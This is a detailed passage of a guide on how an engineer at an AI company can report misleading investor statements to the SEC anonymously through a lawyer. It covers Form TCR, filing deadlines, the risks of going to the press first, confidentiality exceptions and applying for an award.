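### From first contact to signed agreement

The engineer should send the first message from their own device, on a network that the employer doesn't control. An employer can often see what its staff send over its systems, and a search for whistleblower lawyers on a work laptop might identify the engineer before any report exists. For contacting LASST, AIWI advises opening a new encrypted email account and sending only a very general description, a way to reply and possible times to talk. The message should contain nothing that might breach a duty of confidentiality to the employer.

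This caution is reasonable given how AI companies have treated disclosures to outsiders. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in fall 2026, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers dispute this. One of them said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. An engineer who has seen something they weren't supposed to should tell the lawyer how it happened, but only once the conversation is privileged.

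Before hearing the details, the lawyer needs to check for conflicts of interest. A firm that works for the AI company usually can't represent someone against it, and one that works for a major investor may have a similar problem. The engineer can name the company first and withhold their own name until the firm has ruled out the obvious conflicts. This helps keep the engineer's name out of the firm's conflict records, which many of its staff may be able to search.

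Confidentiality usually still protects people who consult a lawyer and then hire someone else. In Baird's case, the Ninth Circuit held that California's privilege also covered what clients said before they hired the lawyer. The engineer can therefore speak to two or three firms, though each conversation adds people who could accidentally reveal something.

Two colleagues who want to report the same thing could share a lawyer. Two witnesses may give the SEC a fuller account, and the SEC allows people to file together. But each would know the other's name, and either could reveal it by mistake or under pressure. A lawyer for both generally can't keep one client's relevant secrets from the other, and might have to drop both if they quarrel over the award or if one wants to go public. Separate lawyers make more sense if the two have different things to lose, for example if one approved the misleading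 presentation.

Before giving their name, the engineer should ask who at the firm will see it, where the firm will keep the signed form and the copy of the passport, and whether anyone outside the firm, such as a technical expert, will learn the name. They should also ask how the lawyer would respond to a subpoena. A good answer is that the lawyer would tell the engineer at once, contest the demand and appeal if necessary. The agreement should state who pays for this work. It should also state whether the fee covers a retaliation lawsuit, because AIWI estimates that legal fees in such cases commonly run from $20,000 to $200,000.

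The agreement should cover the lawyer's withdrawal, which could easily happen in a case that lasts for years. The engineer would then need a new lawyer before claiming an award. The first lawyer would still owe a duty of confidentiality, but would still have the signed form. According to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the SEC can later ask for proof that the whistleblower gave the lawyer this form and proof of identity. The engineer should therefore have the lawyer agree in advance to transfer the file promptly, and should keep a dated copy of the form somewhere the employer can't reach.

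## Preparing and filing the anonymous report

Once the engineer has a lawyer, they can file the report under SEC Rule 21F-9, which in practice means preparing two versions of Form TCR. The engineer signs one under penalty of perjury, and the lawyer keeps it. The lawyer sends the other to the SEC, with the lawyer's contact details in place of the engineer's. The two should otherwise match, so that the engineer has sworn to what the SEC reads.

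The SEC last amended the rule in 2020, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for submitting original information* (2024). The SEC's current *Form TCR*, approved until May 2028, contains the same safeguards.

### Completing the form

Most of the work is in answering question 8, which requires all the relevant facts and an explanation of why they violate securities law. The lawyer should be able to write that explanation using the engineer's facts. For the cancelled safety test, they should quote the sentence in the investor presentation, say when investors saw it, and explain how the engineer knows that the test didn't happen. A long account of the model's dangers won't help much unless it shows why the test mattered to investors.

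Other parts of the form suit AI companies less well. One question is about residential mortgage-backed securities, and the list of complaint types includes misleading offering documents but not contracts that silence staff. The closest type is "other", which covers disputes between employers and employees. A lawyer reporting an exit agreement should therefore cite Rule 21F-17 in the answer to question 8, so that the SEC doesn't mistake the report for an ordinary employment dispute.

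The engineer can leave the name and address boxes empty, but other answers may still identify them. The SEC asks whether the whistleblower has worked for the company, whether and when they complained internally, and how and from whom they got their information. If only one person complained to the head of safety on March 3, anyone at the company who sees that date could work out who filed the report.

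In Question 11, the lawyer can warn the SEC about details that could identify the whistleblower, but is also asked to explain why they would. If the lawyer explains that only four people received a memo, SEC staff can guess that the whistleblower is one of the four. The warning is usually still worth giving, because the whistleblower has more to fear from their manager than from the SEC.

The form also has eight yes-or-no questions about eligibility, such as whether the whistleblower works for a law enforcement body, lives with an SEC employee, or is under criminal investigation over the same matter. Question 7 covers whether any authority has already contacted the whistleblower or their lawyer about the subject. A whistleblower who answers yes can lose the whole award.

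### What the lawyer certifies

The engineer must give the lawyer the completed, signed form before the lawyer submits anything. An email telling the lawyer to go ahead is not enough. The lawyer then certifies four things:

1. They have verified the client's identity.
2. They have reviewed the signed form, and it is true, correct and complete to the best of their knowledge, information and belief.
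3. The client has given "non-waivable" consent for the SEC to receive the signed original if it is concerned that the client may have knowingly lied or used a false document.
4. The lawyer accepts a legal obligation to hand over that original within seven calendar days of the SEC's request.

"Non-waivable" means that the engineer can't take back the consent later, even if they regret making the report.

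### Honest mistakes and the seven-day demand

The SEC can demand the signed form only if it is concerned that the whistleblower may have lied "knowingly and willfully" or used a document they knew was false. An error in the report is not enough. The engineer's declaration promises only that the information is true to the best of their knowledge and belief, so an engineer who honestly misunderstood why the team cancelled a test has not committed perjury.

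However, the rule requires only "concerns", not proof, and provides no hearing before the lawyer must disclose the whistleblower's name. An honest engineer whose mistake looks like a lie could therefore lose their anonymity with the SEC. This would not entitle the employer to the name, and the SEC's duty of confidentiality would still apply.

Careful wording makes this less likely. For example, the engineer can write "My manager told me on March 3 that we had cancelled the test" instead of "The company never ran the test," which would be false if the company ran the test a month later. If the engineer later learns that they were wrong, the lawyer should correct the report promptly, because the declaration also warns against lying in later dealings with the SEC.

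Suppose the engineer shows the lawyer a passport and signs the form on Monday, January 11, 2027. The lawyer outlines the case to SEC staff by phone the next day and files through the SEC's online portal on January 14, attaching a memo about the cancelled test. In June, investigators obtain the company's copy of the memo, which lacks the most damaging sentence, and suspect the engineer forged that sentence. On Thursday, July 1, the lawyer receives a demand for the signed form. Weekends and holidays such as Independence Day count toward the deadline, so the lawyer must produce the form by Thursday, July 8.

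In fact the engineer had saved an early draft, and the company had handed over the final version. The lawyer can explain this right away and ask the staff to withdraw the demand. But the rule doesn't pause the deadline while they consider it. If they don't withdraw the demand in time, they get the engineer's name. The engineer could probably have avoided the problem by saying in January that the memo was a draft.

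The lawyer might also be on vacation that week, so at least one colleague should be able to find the form and respond, though this lets another person learn the engineer's name.

### Using the portal

The lawyer can file online or send a paper form by mail or fax. Almost everyone files online. The SEC's *Online TCR and Form TCR Supporting Statement* (2025) gives three-year averages of about 35,000 online submissions and 170 paper forms a year.

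The portal is the better choice for an anonymous report because it provides a submission number and a copy of the tip, which help prove what the lawyer filed and when. The SEC doesn't confirm receipt of paper forms. The forms' printed instructions give an address in Washington, but the SEC's website directs mail to Chantilly, Virginia, until further notice. A lawyer who must use paper should use the mailing address on the website and keep the mail receipt or fax confirmation.

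The portal logs users out after 60 minutes of inactivity, so the lawyer should finish the text beforehand. The lawyer can then copy the answers into the portal from the form the engineer signed.

On the portal's "About You" page, the SEC asks whether the tip falls under the whistleblower program. The lawyer must choose "yes" and complete the declaration at the end for the client to be eligible for an award and receive the program's stronger confidentiality protections.

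If the lawyer answers "no" by mistake, SEC staff may not realize that the memo with four recipients needs confidentiality protection. The SEC explained in 2020 that when someone files under the program, its staff know how far they may share the whistleblower's information, including with other agencies, and whether those agencies must also keep it confidential. Zuckerman Law's guide to the form, *SEC Whistleblower Program*, quotes this explanation.

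### Filing with a colleague

The portal accepts only one whistleblower per report, so two colleagues who want to file together must submit separate reports. The SEC tells each of them to name the other in their report.

This instruction doesn't work for anonymous whistleblowers. If the engineer files anonymously, a colleague's open report would reveal the engineer's name, and if both file anonymously, they would reveal each other's names. Their lawyers should ask the SEC's Office of the Whistleblower, which runs the program, how to link the reports without names. One possibility is to file the first report, cite its submission number in the second, and then supplement the first report with the second's number.

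The paper form has space for two people and allows extra sheets for more, but it has only one signature line for the whistleblower's declaration, so each client should complete and sign a separate form. If the SEC suspects only one of them of lying, the lawyer can hand over that person's form without naming the others.

### The 30-day limit

A whistleblower has 30 days to file properly after first giving the SEC the information. In the invented example, the lawyer phoned on January 12, so the deadline was February 11. Anyone who misses the deadline cannot receive an award for that information, even if they resubmit it correctly.

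The SEC had already been letting people correct an informal first contact, and in 2020 it wrote the 30-day period into the rule. It also added a waiver, which it must grant if the whistleblower filed properly within 30 days of learning about the requirements and the SEC can easily and unambiguously establish that they otherwise qualify for an award.

Hiring a lawyer for the report counts as learning about the requirements. Suppose an engineer emails an SEC investigator in January under their own name, hears nothing about Form TCR, and hires a lawyer on March 10. They have until April 9 to file the form and ask for the waiver.

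Someone who sends a nameless tip without a lawyer is in a weaker position. The waiver covers failures to use the right filing method or sign the declaration, but the requirement that anonymous tips go through a lawyer is in a separate paragraph of the Code of Federal Regulations that the waiver doesn't mention. The engineer could argue that a lawyer's later filing fixes the problem, but would be relying on the SEC to be lenient. They would also have to prove that they sent the original tip, so it is much safer to hire the lawyer first.

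### Telling a journalist first

If the SEC contacts the engineer before the 30 days are up, or before the engineer has told it anything, the engineer can lose the award because the report would no longer count as voluntary. People who go to the press first are especially at risk.

Desiree Fixler worked for an affiliate of DWS, an asset manager that told investors it applied environmental, social and governance standards when choosing investments. Her case resembles the cancelled safety test because she believed the company was describing safeguards it had not fully put in place. She told her superiors, and the company dismissed her in March 2021. She then went to the Wall Street Journal, which published her allegations and her name on August 1.

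SEC staff read the article and opened an investigation the same day. They contacted Fixler two days later, and she filed Form TCR the day after that. In 2023 the SEC ordered a DWS subsidiary to pay a $19 million penalty. If the agency collected all of it, an award would have been between $1.9 million and $5.7 million. In April 2026 the SEC refused to pay her anything because its staff had contacted her first.

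Fixler pointed out that SEC staff had repeatedly described her cooperation as voluntary. The SEC replied that only the Commission itself can grant an award, so casual remarks by staff don't bind it. A lawyer who hears an investigator call an interview "voluntary" should take it to mean only that the client can refuse.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a similar denial that month. A man the court called John Doe had given journalists information about a large company. A congressional committee contacted him within days and the SEC within months, but he did not file Form TCR until more than eleven months after the SEC's first contact. In *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Judge Rogers (2026) explained that whistleblowers may talk to the press as long as they tell the SEC, or another authority listed in its rules, before any of them asks. Doe argued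 that the denial punished him for speaking to journalists. Rogers disagreed because Doe could have told the SEC first or at the same time.

Doe's side has a reasonable complaint about fairness, since the SEC opened its case because of what he had told the press and doesn't dispute that his information was critical. Refusing to pay whistleblowers like him might discourage others from speaking out. But the rule is easy to follow for anyone who knows about it, and it gives people a reason to tell the agency before a newspaper does.

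Doe also won part of his appeal. The SEC can exempt people from its rules when this serves the public interest and protects investors, and it has occasionally waived the requirement that a report be voluntary. In 2019, it did so for two people whose employer had never told them that an authority had requested information from relevant staff. The SEC had rejected Doe's exemption request in a footnote without discussing such cases, so the court ordered it to reconsider. He still may not receive an award.

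The courts may still reject the SEC's definition of "voluntarily". Doe argued on appeal that the word means "of one's own free will", but the court refused to consider this because he hadn't first raised it with the SEC. Fixler did raise it, and the SEC responded by citing a different dictionary, which defines a voluntary act as one that nobody else has prompted. In May, her lawyers asked the same court to review the SEC's decision (Kohn and Yoder, 2026, *Petition for Review*), so the court could settle the question. Until a court says otherwise, whistleblowers should assume that the SEC's definition applies.

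If the SEC wins a separate case before the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, someone who publishes before reporting to the agency could also lose the award, even if they file before investigators call. The SEC argues in that case that a report must itself lead to the successful action. The National Whistleblower Center, which supports the whistleblowers in the case, writes in *The Importance of NWC’s Amicus Brief in Doe v. SEC* that the agency's position excludes people whose public disclosures start an investigation and who file Form TCR later.

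An engineer who wants to report to the SEC and also talk to a journalist should have the lawyer file the report first, save the submission number, and then talk to the journalist. The article may still give the employer new clues about who made the report.

### Telling the company or another agency first

Going to another public authority first is less risky than going to the press. If the engineer volunteers the information to a state attorney general or a congressional committee before anyone asks for it, the SEC will also treat the engineer's later report as voluntary. But the engineer must still file Form TCR with the SEC, because a report to another authority doesn't replace it and may not reach the SEC.

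Someone at an AI company could easily run into this problem. An engineer worried about biological weapons might go to a national security official first and think of the SEC only months later, after learning what the company told investors. By then a congressional committee may have asked them about the cancelled test.

If a whistleblower reports inside the company first and then files with the SEC within 120 days, the agency treats the filing as though it had arrived on the day of the internal report. In 2011 the SEC also made participation in a company's internal reporting system a reason to increase an award, to encourage internal reports without requiring them.

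This benefit carries a serious risk for someone who wants to stay anonymous, because an internal complaint usually puts the engineer's name in the company's records, next to the same allegation that investigators may later ask about. An engineer who has already complained should file within the 120 days. One who hasn't should ask the lawyer whether the chance of a larger award justifies becoming an obvious suspect.

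### Documents that identify the engineer

A document can identify its source even if the lawyer blacks out every name in the text. A file's metadata may show who created or last edited it. A screenshot may include the user's initials or a private message notification. Some companies put a different invisible mark in each person's copy of a sensitive document.

The lawyer can send the SEC a copy with these details removed, keep the original file untouched, and tell the SEC what they removed and that the original still exists. Without that explanation, the SEC might suspect that the altered document is a forgery. If investigators need to verify the document, they can discuss with the lawyer how to do so without exposing the client.

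Retyping a memo removes metadata and most hidden marks, but the retyped copy is poor evidence that the memo exists. It may be safer to describe the document precisely enough for investigators to request it from the company. Question 9 allows this because it also covers documents the whistleblower doesn't have. The SEC's request might still alert the company, but the whistleblower wouldn't have to copy anything.

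An engineer who does copy documents should take only what the report needs. Zuckerman Law describes *Erhart v. BofI*, in which a federal judge held that whistleblowers may take an "appropriate" amount of company material to report fraud. Copying is more likely to be appropriate if the person has access to the documents through their normal work, selects them carefully, and takes only those related to the violation. The judge warned that "vast and indiscriminate" copying might not be protected in the same way. Copying the memo and the investor presentation would probably meet this standard, but copying the entire folder of safety evaluations might not.

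### The company's legal advice

Some of the engineer's best evidence may be in messages to or from the company's lawyers. For example, a manager might have asked in-house counsel whether the presentation should mention the cancelled test. The company's attorney-client privilege may cover the answer, and the engineer usually can't waive it.

Including privileged communications in the report can weaken both the whistleblower's claim to an award and the SEC's case. With some exceptions, the SEC's rules don't count information from these communications as original. If investigators read privileged messages, the company could try to keep the messages, or anything investigators learned from them, out of court.

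Question 10 requires whistleblowers to identify any information they got from a lawyer or in a conversation with a lawyer present. An engineer may not know whether a particular message is privileged, since copying a lawyer on an email doesn't automatically make it privileged. They should tell their own lawyer that the message exists before forwarding it. A lawyer who thinks the SEC needs the message can ask for a "taint team", a separate group of staff who screen out privileged material before the investigators see it.

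### Getting the SEC to read the report

SEC staff may not read a report even if it is filed correctly. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC’s Misuse of TCR System Has Consequences for SEC Whistleblowers* describes a February 2026 case in which the SEC denied an award to someone who had filed correctly, because staff had not reviewed the report. The whistleblower argued that the report overlapped with the SEC's case and that investigators should have searched the tip database.

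Investigators could have learned the same facts elsewhere, so this overlap doesn't show that the SEC used the information. The publication, which campaigns for whistleblowers, treats the overlap as evidence that the SEC did, but its criticism of the system is fair. The SEC requires Form TCR partly so that it can collect tips in one place and connect them, and here a whistleblower lost an award because nobody had made the connection.

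The engineer's lawyer can make this less likely by giving both the company's exact legal name and the name most people know it by. The legal name matters because an AI developer may have several related companies, only one of which sells shares to investors. The lawyer should also name the product, the funding round and the people who approved the presentation, unless this would point to the engineer. If the SEC is already investigating the company, the lawyer should contact the investigators directly and give them the submission number.

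## Who can learn the name after filing, up to the payment of an award

After the lawyer files the report, the SEC's Office of Market Intelligence reviews it and decides whether to send it to investigators. The agency should learn the engineer's name only if the engineer accidentally reveals it, if staff suspect a deliberate lie and demand the signed form, or if the engineer applies for an award.

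The first review can be frustrating because the SEC says little about it. Platt (2023) points out in *Going Dark(er)* that the agency has never disclosed how often the office refers tips for further investigation. In 2021 it was tracking more than 1,300 matters in which a whistleblower's tip had prompted an inquiry or gone to enforcement staff. The engineer may hear nothing for months, which could mean that investigators are working on the report or that nobody has read it.

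### Answering investigators' questions

If SEC investigators are interested in a tip, they contact the lawyer. Drawing on their experience representing whistleblowers, Stock and Zuckerman write in *Anonymous Whistleblowing* that investigators often ask for a telephone interview. The whistleblower can refuse, let the lawyer answer, or join the call without giving a name. Investigators may also ask for more documents.

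Written questions are safer than a call because the lawyer can pass them to the engineer and remove identifying details from the answers before sending them back. On a call, the engineer might mention having been in the room on March 3, and an investigator would probably write that down. Written questions are slower, though, and investigators can't easily follow up on a surprising answer.

Refusing to give any further help can hurt a whistleblower's chance of an award. By the end of fiscal year 2019, 67 people had won awards, and the SEC (2019) reported that nearly all of them had given further help after their first tip, such as by answering questions or testifying. The SEC's *2021 Annual Report to Congress* (2021) describes a whistleblower who, despite serious money problems, flew to another country to give investigators information. An anonymous whistleblower can do a lot through a lawyer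 but probably couldn't give this kind of help.

The engineer must also decide how much to reveal about their job. Stock and Zuckerman note that a tip is more credible if it comes from a senior insider, who probably knows who authorized the fraud, but that describing the insider's position can identify them. The lawyer could start by saying that the client has direct knowledge of the testing schedule, and hold back the client's role in designing the test unless investigators doubt the report.

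Testifying anonymously is much harder, because a witness under oath has to say who they are. If the case goes to trial, the SEC must tell the defendant which witnesses it plans to call, and the defendant's lawyers can cross-examine them. A written statement from an unnamed person is weak evidence because nobody can test how that person knows what happened.

Investigators therefore use an anonymous report mainly to find other evidence. For the cancelled safety test, they could ask for the testing records and question whoever prepared the investor presentation. The records should show whether the test took place, and that might be enough. If the best evidence is something a manager told the engineer in private, it probably won't be, and the engineer might have to choose between giving the SEC their name and letting the case fail.

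Investigators who don't know who sent the report might also subpoena the whole team, including the engineer. The engineer would have to answer truthfully, and the company might offer to pay for a lawyer. The engineer should call their own lawyer before accepting. Asking the SEC to drop the subpoena could reveal to its staff that the engineer sent the report, and turning down the company's lawyer could make the company suspicious. The subpoena wouldn't make the report involuntary, because the engineer filed it first.

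### The duty of secrecy and its exceptions

Section 21F(h)(2) requires the SEC to protect whistleblowers' identities. That section and SEC Rule 21F-7, *Confidentiality of submissions*, contain the exceptions.

The first exception lets the SEC reveal identifying information to a defendant when the law requires it, either in a case the SEC has filed or in a public case filed by another authority that received the information from the SEC. It doesn't allow an investigator to tell the company who the whistleblower is while the SEC is still deciding whether to sue. The exception matters less if the company settles as soon as the SEC files its case, as KBR and Monolith did, because there is no trial to prepare for. A fraud case over the cancelled test is riskier for the whistleblower, since a company that denies the accusation will want to know who made it.

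The second exception allows the SEC to share information with other authorities if it decides that this is necessary to carry out the Securities Exchange Act and protect investors. They include:

- the Justice Department and other federal regulators
- state regulators, and state attorneys general in criminal investigations
- the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors
- self-regulatory organizations, such as the one that supervises brokers
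- foreign securities regulators and law enforcement agencies

The American bodies on this list take on the same duty of confidentiality as the SEC, but foreign ones don't, and the SEC decides what assurances to ask of them. This could matter to a whistleblower in an AI company's London office, because the SEC might share their name with a British regulator on terms they never see.

Congress also made an exception for criminal investigations. The Attorney General may present the evidence to a grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges, and may share it with potential witnesses or defendants while the investigation continues. Prosecutors can use this exception before they charge anyone, whereas the first applies only after an authority has filed a public case. Deliberately lying to investors can be a crime as well as a civil violation, so prosecutors may get involved in the engineer's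 case.

Finally, the SEC may make disclosures that the Privacy Act allows. The act restricts how federal agencies share records about individuals, but it has exceptions, including for congressional committees, court orders and "routine uses" that an agency has announced in advance.

An anonymous filing helps with all of these exceptions because the SEC can't disclose a name it doesn't have. If the SEC sends the report to prosecutors, they see only the lawyer's name. They could try to make the lawyer identify the client, and the lawyer would have to rely on the uncertain privilege from Baird's case. Even so, prosecutors would face an extra obstacle, and the engineer would probably hear about the attempt. A whistleblower who filed confidentially might never know that their name had gone to another agency.

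But the SEC can still share the rest of the file, including any details that point to one person.

### Public records requests

The company, a journalist or a competitor could request the report under the Freedom of Information Act, but the SEC should withhold anything covered by the exemption for whistleblowers' identifying information.

People who submit information to the SEC can also use a general procedure to ask it not to release that information under the act. The procedure applies only where no more specific one exists. It creates no right to secrecy and doesn't limit what the agency can disclose in other contexts, such as a lawsuit. It therefore adds little protection for the engineer's name, though the lawyer might use it for an attachment sensitive for some other reason.

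The lawyer's name is less safe, as Platt's public records requests showed. A list of award winners' lawyers could help an employer that already knew which law firm the engineer had called. By the time of an award, though, the engineer may have left the company.

### Court discovery

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. A company fighting the SEC over the cancelled test might demand the original report and the name of whoever sent it.

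The SEC would probably invoke the informer's privilege, which lets the government withhold the names of people who report violations of the law. The leading case is *Roviaro v. United States* (1957). Prosecutors accused Albert Roviaro of selling heroin to a government informer, "John Doe", whom they refused to identify. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction, holding that the privilege does not apply when the informer's identity is relevant and helpful to the defense, or essential to a fair decision. Doe was the only other participant in the deal, so he might have been the only person who could contradict the government's witnesses.

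*Roviaro* was a criminal case, and courts tend to protect informers more strongly in civil cases, where nobody risks prison. But its reasoning suggests which whistleblowers are most likely to have their names disclosed. If the engineer only told investigators where to find a memo, the company can dispute what the memo means without knowing who mentioned it. The engineer is more like Doe if he or she was alone with the manager who ordered the cancellation, because the company would then have a good argument that it needed to question the only other witness.

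If the engineer filed anonymously, the SEC can truthfully answer that it doesn't know the name. The company could then ask for the lawyer's name and subpoena the lawyer. It could also argue that the SEC controls the signed form in the lawyer's file, because courts often require a party to produce documents it has a legal right to obtain. The SEC has a right to the form only if it is concerned that the engineer may have lied, so this argument should fail in an ordinary case. The argument would be stronger if the company had persuaded investigators that the engineer forged something.

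The Supreme Court also said the informer's privilege ends once the people who would resent the report know who made it. If the company has already worked out that the engineer is the source, the SEC has much less left to protect.

### The Pipeline notebook

The SEC can also expose a whistleblower by mistake. The best-known example involves Pipeline Trading Systems, which ran a private platform where large investors could trade shares without revealing their plans to the market. In October 2011, Pipeline agreed to pay $1 million to settle SEC charges that it had failed to tell customers its own affiliate was on the other side of most of their trades.

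In 2012 the Wall Street Journal reported that an SEC lawyer had exposed the whistleblower during this investigation. While questioning an executive, the lawyer showed them a notebook the whistleblower had kept. The executive recognized the handwriting.

An anonymous report wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, because the SEC lawyer could expose the whistleblower through the notebook without knowing their name. If the whistleblower's own lawyer had submitted the same notebook with an anonymous Form TCR, and an investigator had shown it to the same executive, the executive would still have learned who the whistleblower was.

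Anonymity could even make such a mistake more likely, because an investigator who knows nothing about the source has to guess which documents are risky and who might recognize them. If the investigator knew that the whistleblower worked on the trading desk, for example, they could see the danger in showing a notebook to the head of that desk.

But a careful lawyer could have prevented the mistake. They could have kept the notebook and sent a typed version of the relevant entries, explaining that the original existed. They could also have warned the SEC in writing not to show the notebook to anyone at Pipeline. Form TCR now has a question for such warnings, but the SEC introduced the form only in August 2011, two months before the settlement. Someone who files under their own name can take the same precautions, so this protection comes from good preparation more than from anonymity.

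A colleague might recognize the engineer's handwriting, a phrase the engineer often uses, a way of labeling charts, or a comment in the margin of a draft. The lawyer should ask investigators to contact the lawyer before showing a witness any of the engineer's documents, and to get the company's own copy first if there is one. A manager who is questioned about a copy the company handed over has less reason to wonder who supplied it.

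This request doesn't bind the SEC. Section 21F lets whistleblowers sue an employer that retaliates, but gives them no similar right to sue the SEC for revealing who they are. The engineer's best protection is to avoid giving the SEC anything a colleague would recognize, unless the case needs it.

### Applying for the award

The SEC publishes a "Notice of Covered Action" on its website for every case that produces more than $1 million in sanctions, whether or not a whistleblower was involved. The company therefore can't tell from the notice whether anyone reported it.

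A whistleblower then has 90 calendar days to apply on Form WB-APP. Suppose the AI company pays $10 million to settle the case about the cancelled test, and the SEC posts the notice on Friday, March 1, 2030. The Office of the Whistleblower must receive the form by Thursday, May 30, even if it was mailed earlier.

The SEC sometimes alerts whistleblowers who have worked with its investigators, but whistleblowers are responsible for meeting the deadline themselves. The SEC once denied awards to two people who applied about two years late, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision. An anonymous whistleblower depends on the lawyer to notice the posting, possibly years after the report. The engineer should also sign up for the SEC's email alerts about new notices, using a private account.

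The engineer must sign the form in their own name, and the Office of the Whistleblower must verify their identity before paying anything. Many people may handle the application. The office had 18 staff attorneys in September 2024, and its attorneys consult the investigators who worked on the case. Other SEC lawyers review the recommendation, and then a committee of senior enforcement officials makes a preliminary decision. The SEC's commissioners make the final decision. If the engineer also claims a share of money that another agency collected, the SEC may need to consult that agency too.

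The SEC gets the name before it decides whether to pay. The SEC says it denied awards to 275 people and granted them to 48 in fiscal year 2025. Many of the denied claims were probably hopeless, since some people repeatedly apply for cases they had nothing to do with. But a whistleblower with a reasonable claim can still give the SEC their name and get nothing. Before the engineer applies, the lawyer should ask investigators whether they used the report. Their answer won't bind the agency, as Fixler learned, but a clear "no" could save the engineer from giving up their name for nothing.

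The engineer may also have to give the SEC their name before the case is over. The 90 days to apply start when the SEC publishes the notice, but under the Code of Federal Regulations its staff don't evaluate claims until all appeals in the case are over. If the AI company lost at trial and appealed, the engineer would have to apply before the appeal was decided. If the appeals court then ordered a new trial, the SEC could no longer say that it didn't know the engineer's name. The same could happen if the company settled but its chief executive did not.

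Another applicant who disagrees with the preliminary decision can ask for the records behind it within 30 days. The SEC removes information that could identify other whistleblowers from these records and makes the applicant sign a confidentiality agreement. This protects the engineer if a colleague reported the same test separately. But a colleague who knows the events well might still recognize an account of them.

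### How much the engineer would receive

If the largest possible award is $5 million or less, the SEC normally pays the maximum of 30 percent. In the example, this would be $3 million before the lawyer's fee. The SEC followed this practice in about 90 percent of eligible cases in fiscal year 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

The SEC can reduce an award if the whistleblower took part in the violation, waited too long to report it, interfered with the company's internal reporting system, or gave only limited help. It might therefore pay less to an anonymous whistleblower who refuses every call and leaves most questions unanswered to avoid being identified. In fiscal year 2025, it reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay.

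### Redacted orders and "John Doe" cases

The SEC publishes its award decisions after removing anything that could identify the whistleblower. The SEC says this typically includes the award percentage and the name of the case. Platt adds that the orders don't disclose the kind of misconduct or the whistleblower's connection to the company. He cites a 2022 Bloomberg report that the SEC had not named a company in a final award order since 2017.

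Readers can still use the award amount to guess which case it came from. In 2024, for example, the SEC paid $1.5 million to someone who had noticed conduct similar to that in an earlier case. If that was 30 percent of what the SEC collected, the total was about $5 million, and anyone can search the SEC's public list of cases for penalties of that size. The match would be uncertain because the SEC may not have collected the full penalty, and several whistleblowers may have shared the award. At most, a company might learn that someone had reported it, but not who that person was.

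Platt agrees that the SEC needs some secrecy to protect whistleblowers, but argues that it uses this as an excuse to withhold information that couldn't identify anyone. In 2022, for instance, it stopped reporting how many award winners were insiders and how many had complained internally first, though it published the insider figure again in 2024. Platt is right that such totals would hardly help an employer find one person among dozens of winners. Hiding the name of the case is easier to defend, because it prevents a company from learning that it had a whistleblower at all.

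A whistleblower can also lose their anonymity in a dispute over an award. In March 2022 the SEC awarded $14 million to Carson Block, an investor who bets against companies he believes are fraudulent. The SEC's order didn't name him. In July someone sued him over the award, and news coverage of the lawsuit made his name public. Something similar could happen to the engineer if a colleague who helped with the report later demanded a share. They should agree in writing, through their lawyers, on how to divide any award and how to settle disagreements privately.

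Someone whose claim the SEC denies can appeal to a federal appeals court within 30 days. Court records are normally public, so whistleblowers often ask to appear as "John Doe" or "Jane Doe". The judges decide whether to allow this, weighing the public's interest in open courts against risks such as retaliation. The SEC already knows Doe's name from Form WB-APP, so the false name hides it only from the public and the employer.

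The court's opinion can still contain clues to the whistleblower's identity. Judge Rogers's public opinion about the man who had talked to journalists left out his name but described the order of events. Someone at the company who remembered the news stories might have recognized the case.

Courts sometimes seal the opinion as well. On September 1, 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled in another case named *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission*. It released only a notice with the case number, the names of the three judges, and a statement that the opinion was under seal. The public can't tell from the notice who won or why. This protects Doe well, but other whistleblowers can't learn from the decision. The engineer's lawyer can't read it, even if it interprets a deadline or an exclusion that also affects the engineer.

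### Giving up the award

The engineer can avoid giving the SEC their name by not applying for an award. They can send the report anonymously, help investigators through the lawyer for years, and decide whether to apply during the 90 days after the notice. By then they will know how large the penalty was, whether they still work for the company, and perhaps whether anyone there suspects them.

In the example, this choice would cost the engineer about $3 million before the lawyer's fee. The SEC would never have their name in its files, so it could not leak the name or have to disclose it later. That seems a high price for someone who trusts the SEC and mainly fears their employer, because the SEC's duty of secrecy continues after the application. It might be worth paying for someone who expects a criminal trial or further lawsuits, in which a court could order the SEC to reveal what it knows.

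A lawyer working for a share of the award would earn nothing, perhaps after years of work, if the client decided not to apply. This gives the lawyer a reason to play down the risks of Form WB-APP. The fee agreement should therefore state that the client can decline to apply, and whether the client would then owe the lawyer anything.

Even if the engineer gives up the award, the lawyer still has the signed form, which the SEC could demand if it suspected a lie.

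### How many people win awards

The SEC published its latest annual whistleblower report on November 16, 2026. The figures for that year come from the law firm Constantine's summary, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026).

| Fiscal year | Awards to individuals | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | more than $255 million |
| 2025 | 48 | more than $60 million |
| 2026 | 65 | more than $158 million |

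The SEC counts each member of a group separately, and counts someone twice if they win awards in two orders, so the number of different people may be slightly lower than the table shows.

Smoak believes that the SEC has become less generous, although it still strongly supports the program. The annual totals are weak evidence either way because a few large awards can change them so much. Two people shared about $98 million in 2024, and without that money the year's total would have been close to the total for 2026. Awards were even more uneven in fiscal year 2018, when five of the 13 recipients received about $137 million of the more than $168 million awarded (SEC, 2018).

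It's harder to find out how many award recipients filed anonymously. According to the SEC's 2016 annual report, cited by Stock and Zuckerman, almost a quarter of recipients had reported anonymously through a lawyer. About half of all recipients had a lawyer when they first reported, so about half of those who started with a lawyer chose to be anonymous.

The "almost a quarter" figure dates from 2016 and probably represents only five to eleven people, since the SEC had paid 22 whistleblowers by the end of fiscal year 2015 and had made awards to 46 by the end of 2017. The SEC's profiles of winners for 2019, 2021, 2024 and 2025 don't include an updated share.

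Even a current figure wouldn't show whether filing anonymously improves the engineer's chance of an award. The engineer would also need to know how many of the people who won nothing had filed anonymously. If anonymous whistleblowers won a quarter of the awards, they did as well as everyone else if they also sent a quarter of the tips, and far better if they sent only 5 percent. Even then, the difference might be only because lawyers turn away weak cases. Platt has criticized the SEC for not publishing comparisons between successful and unsuccessful tips.

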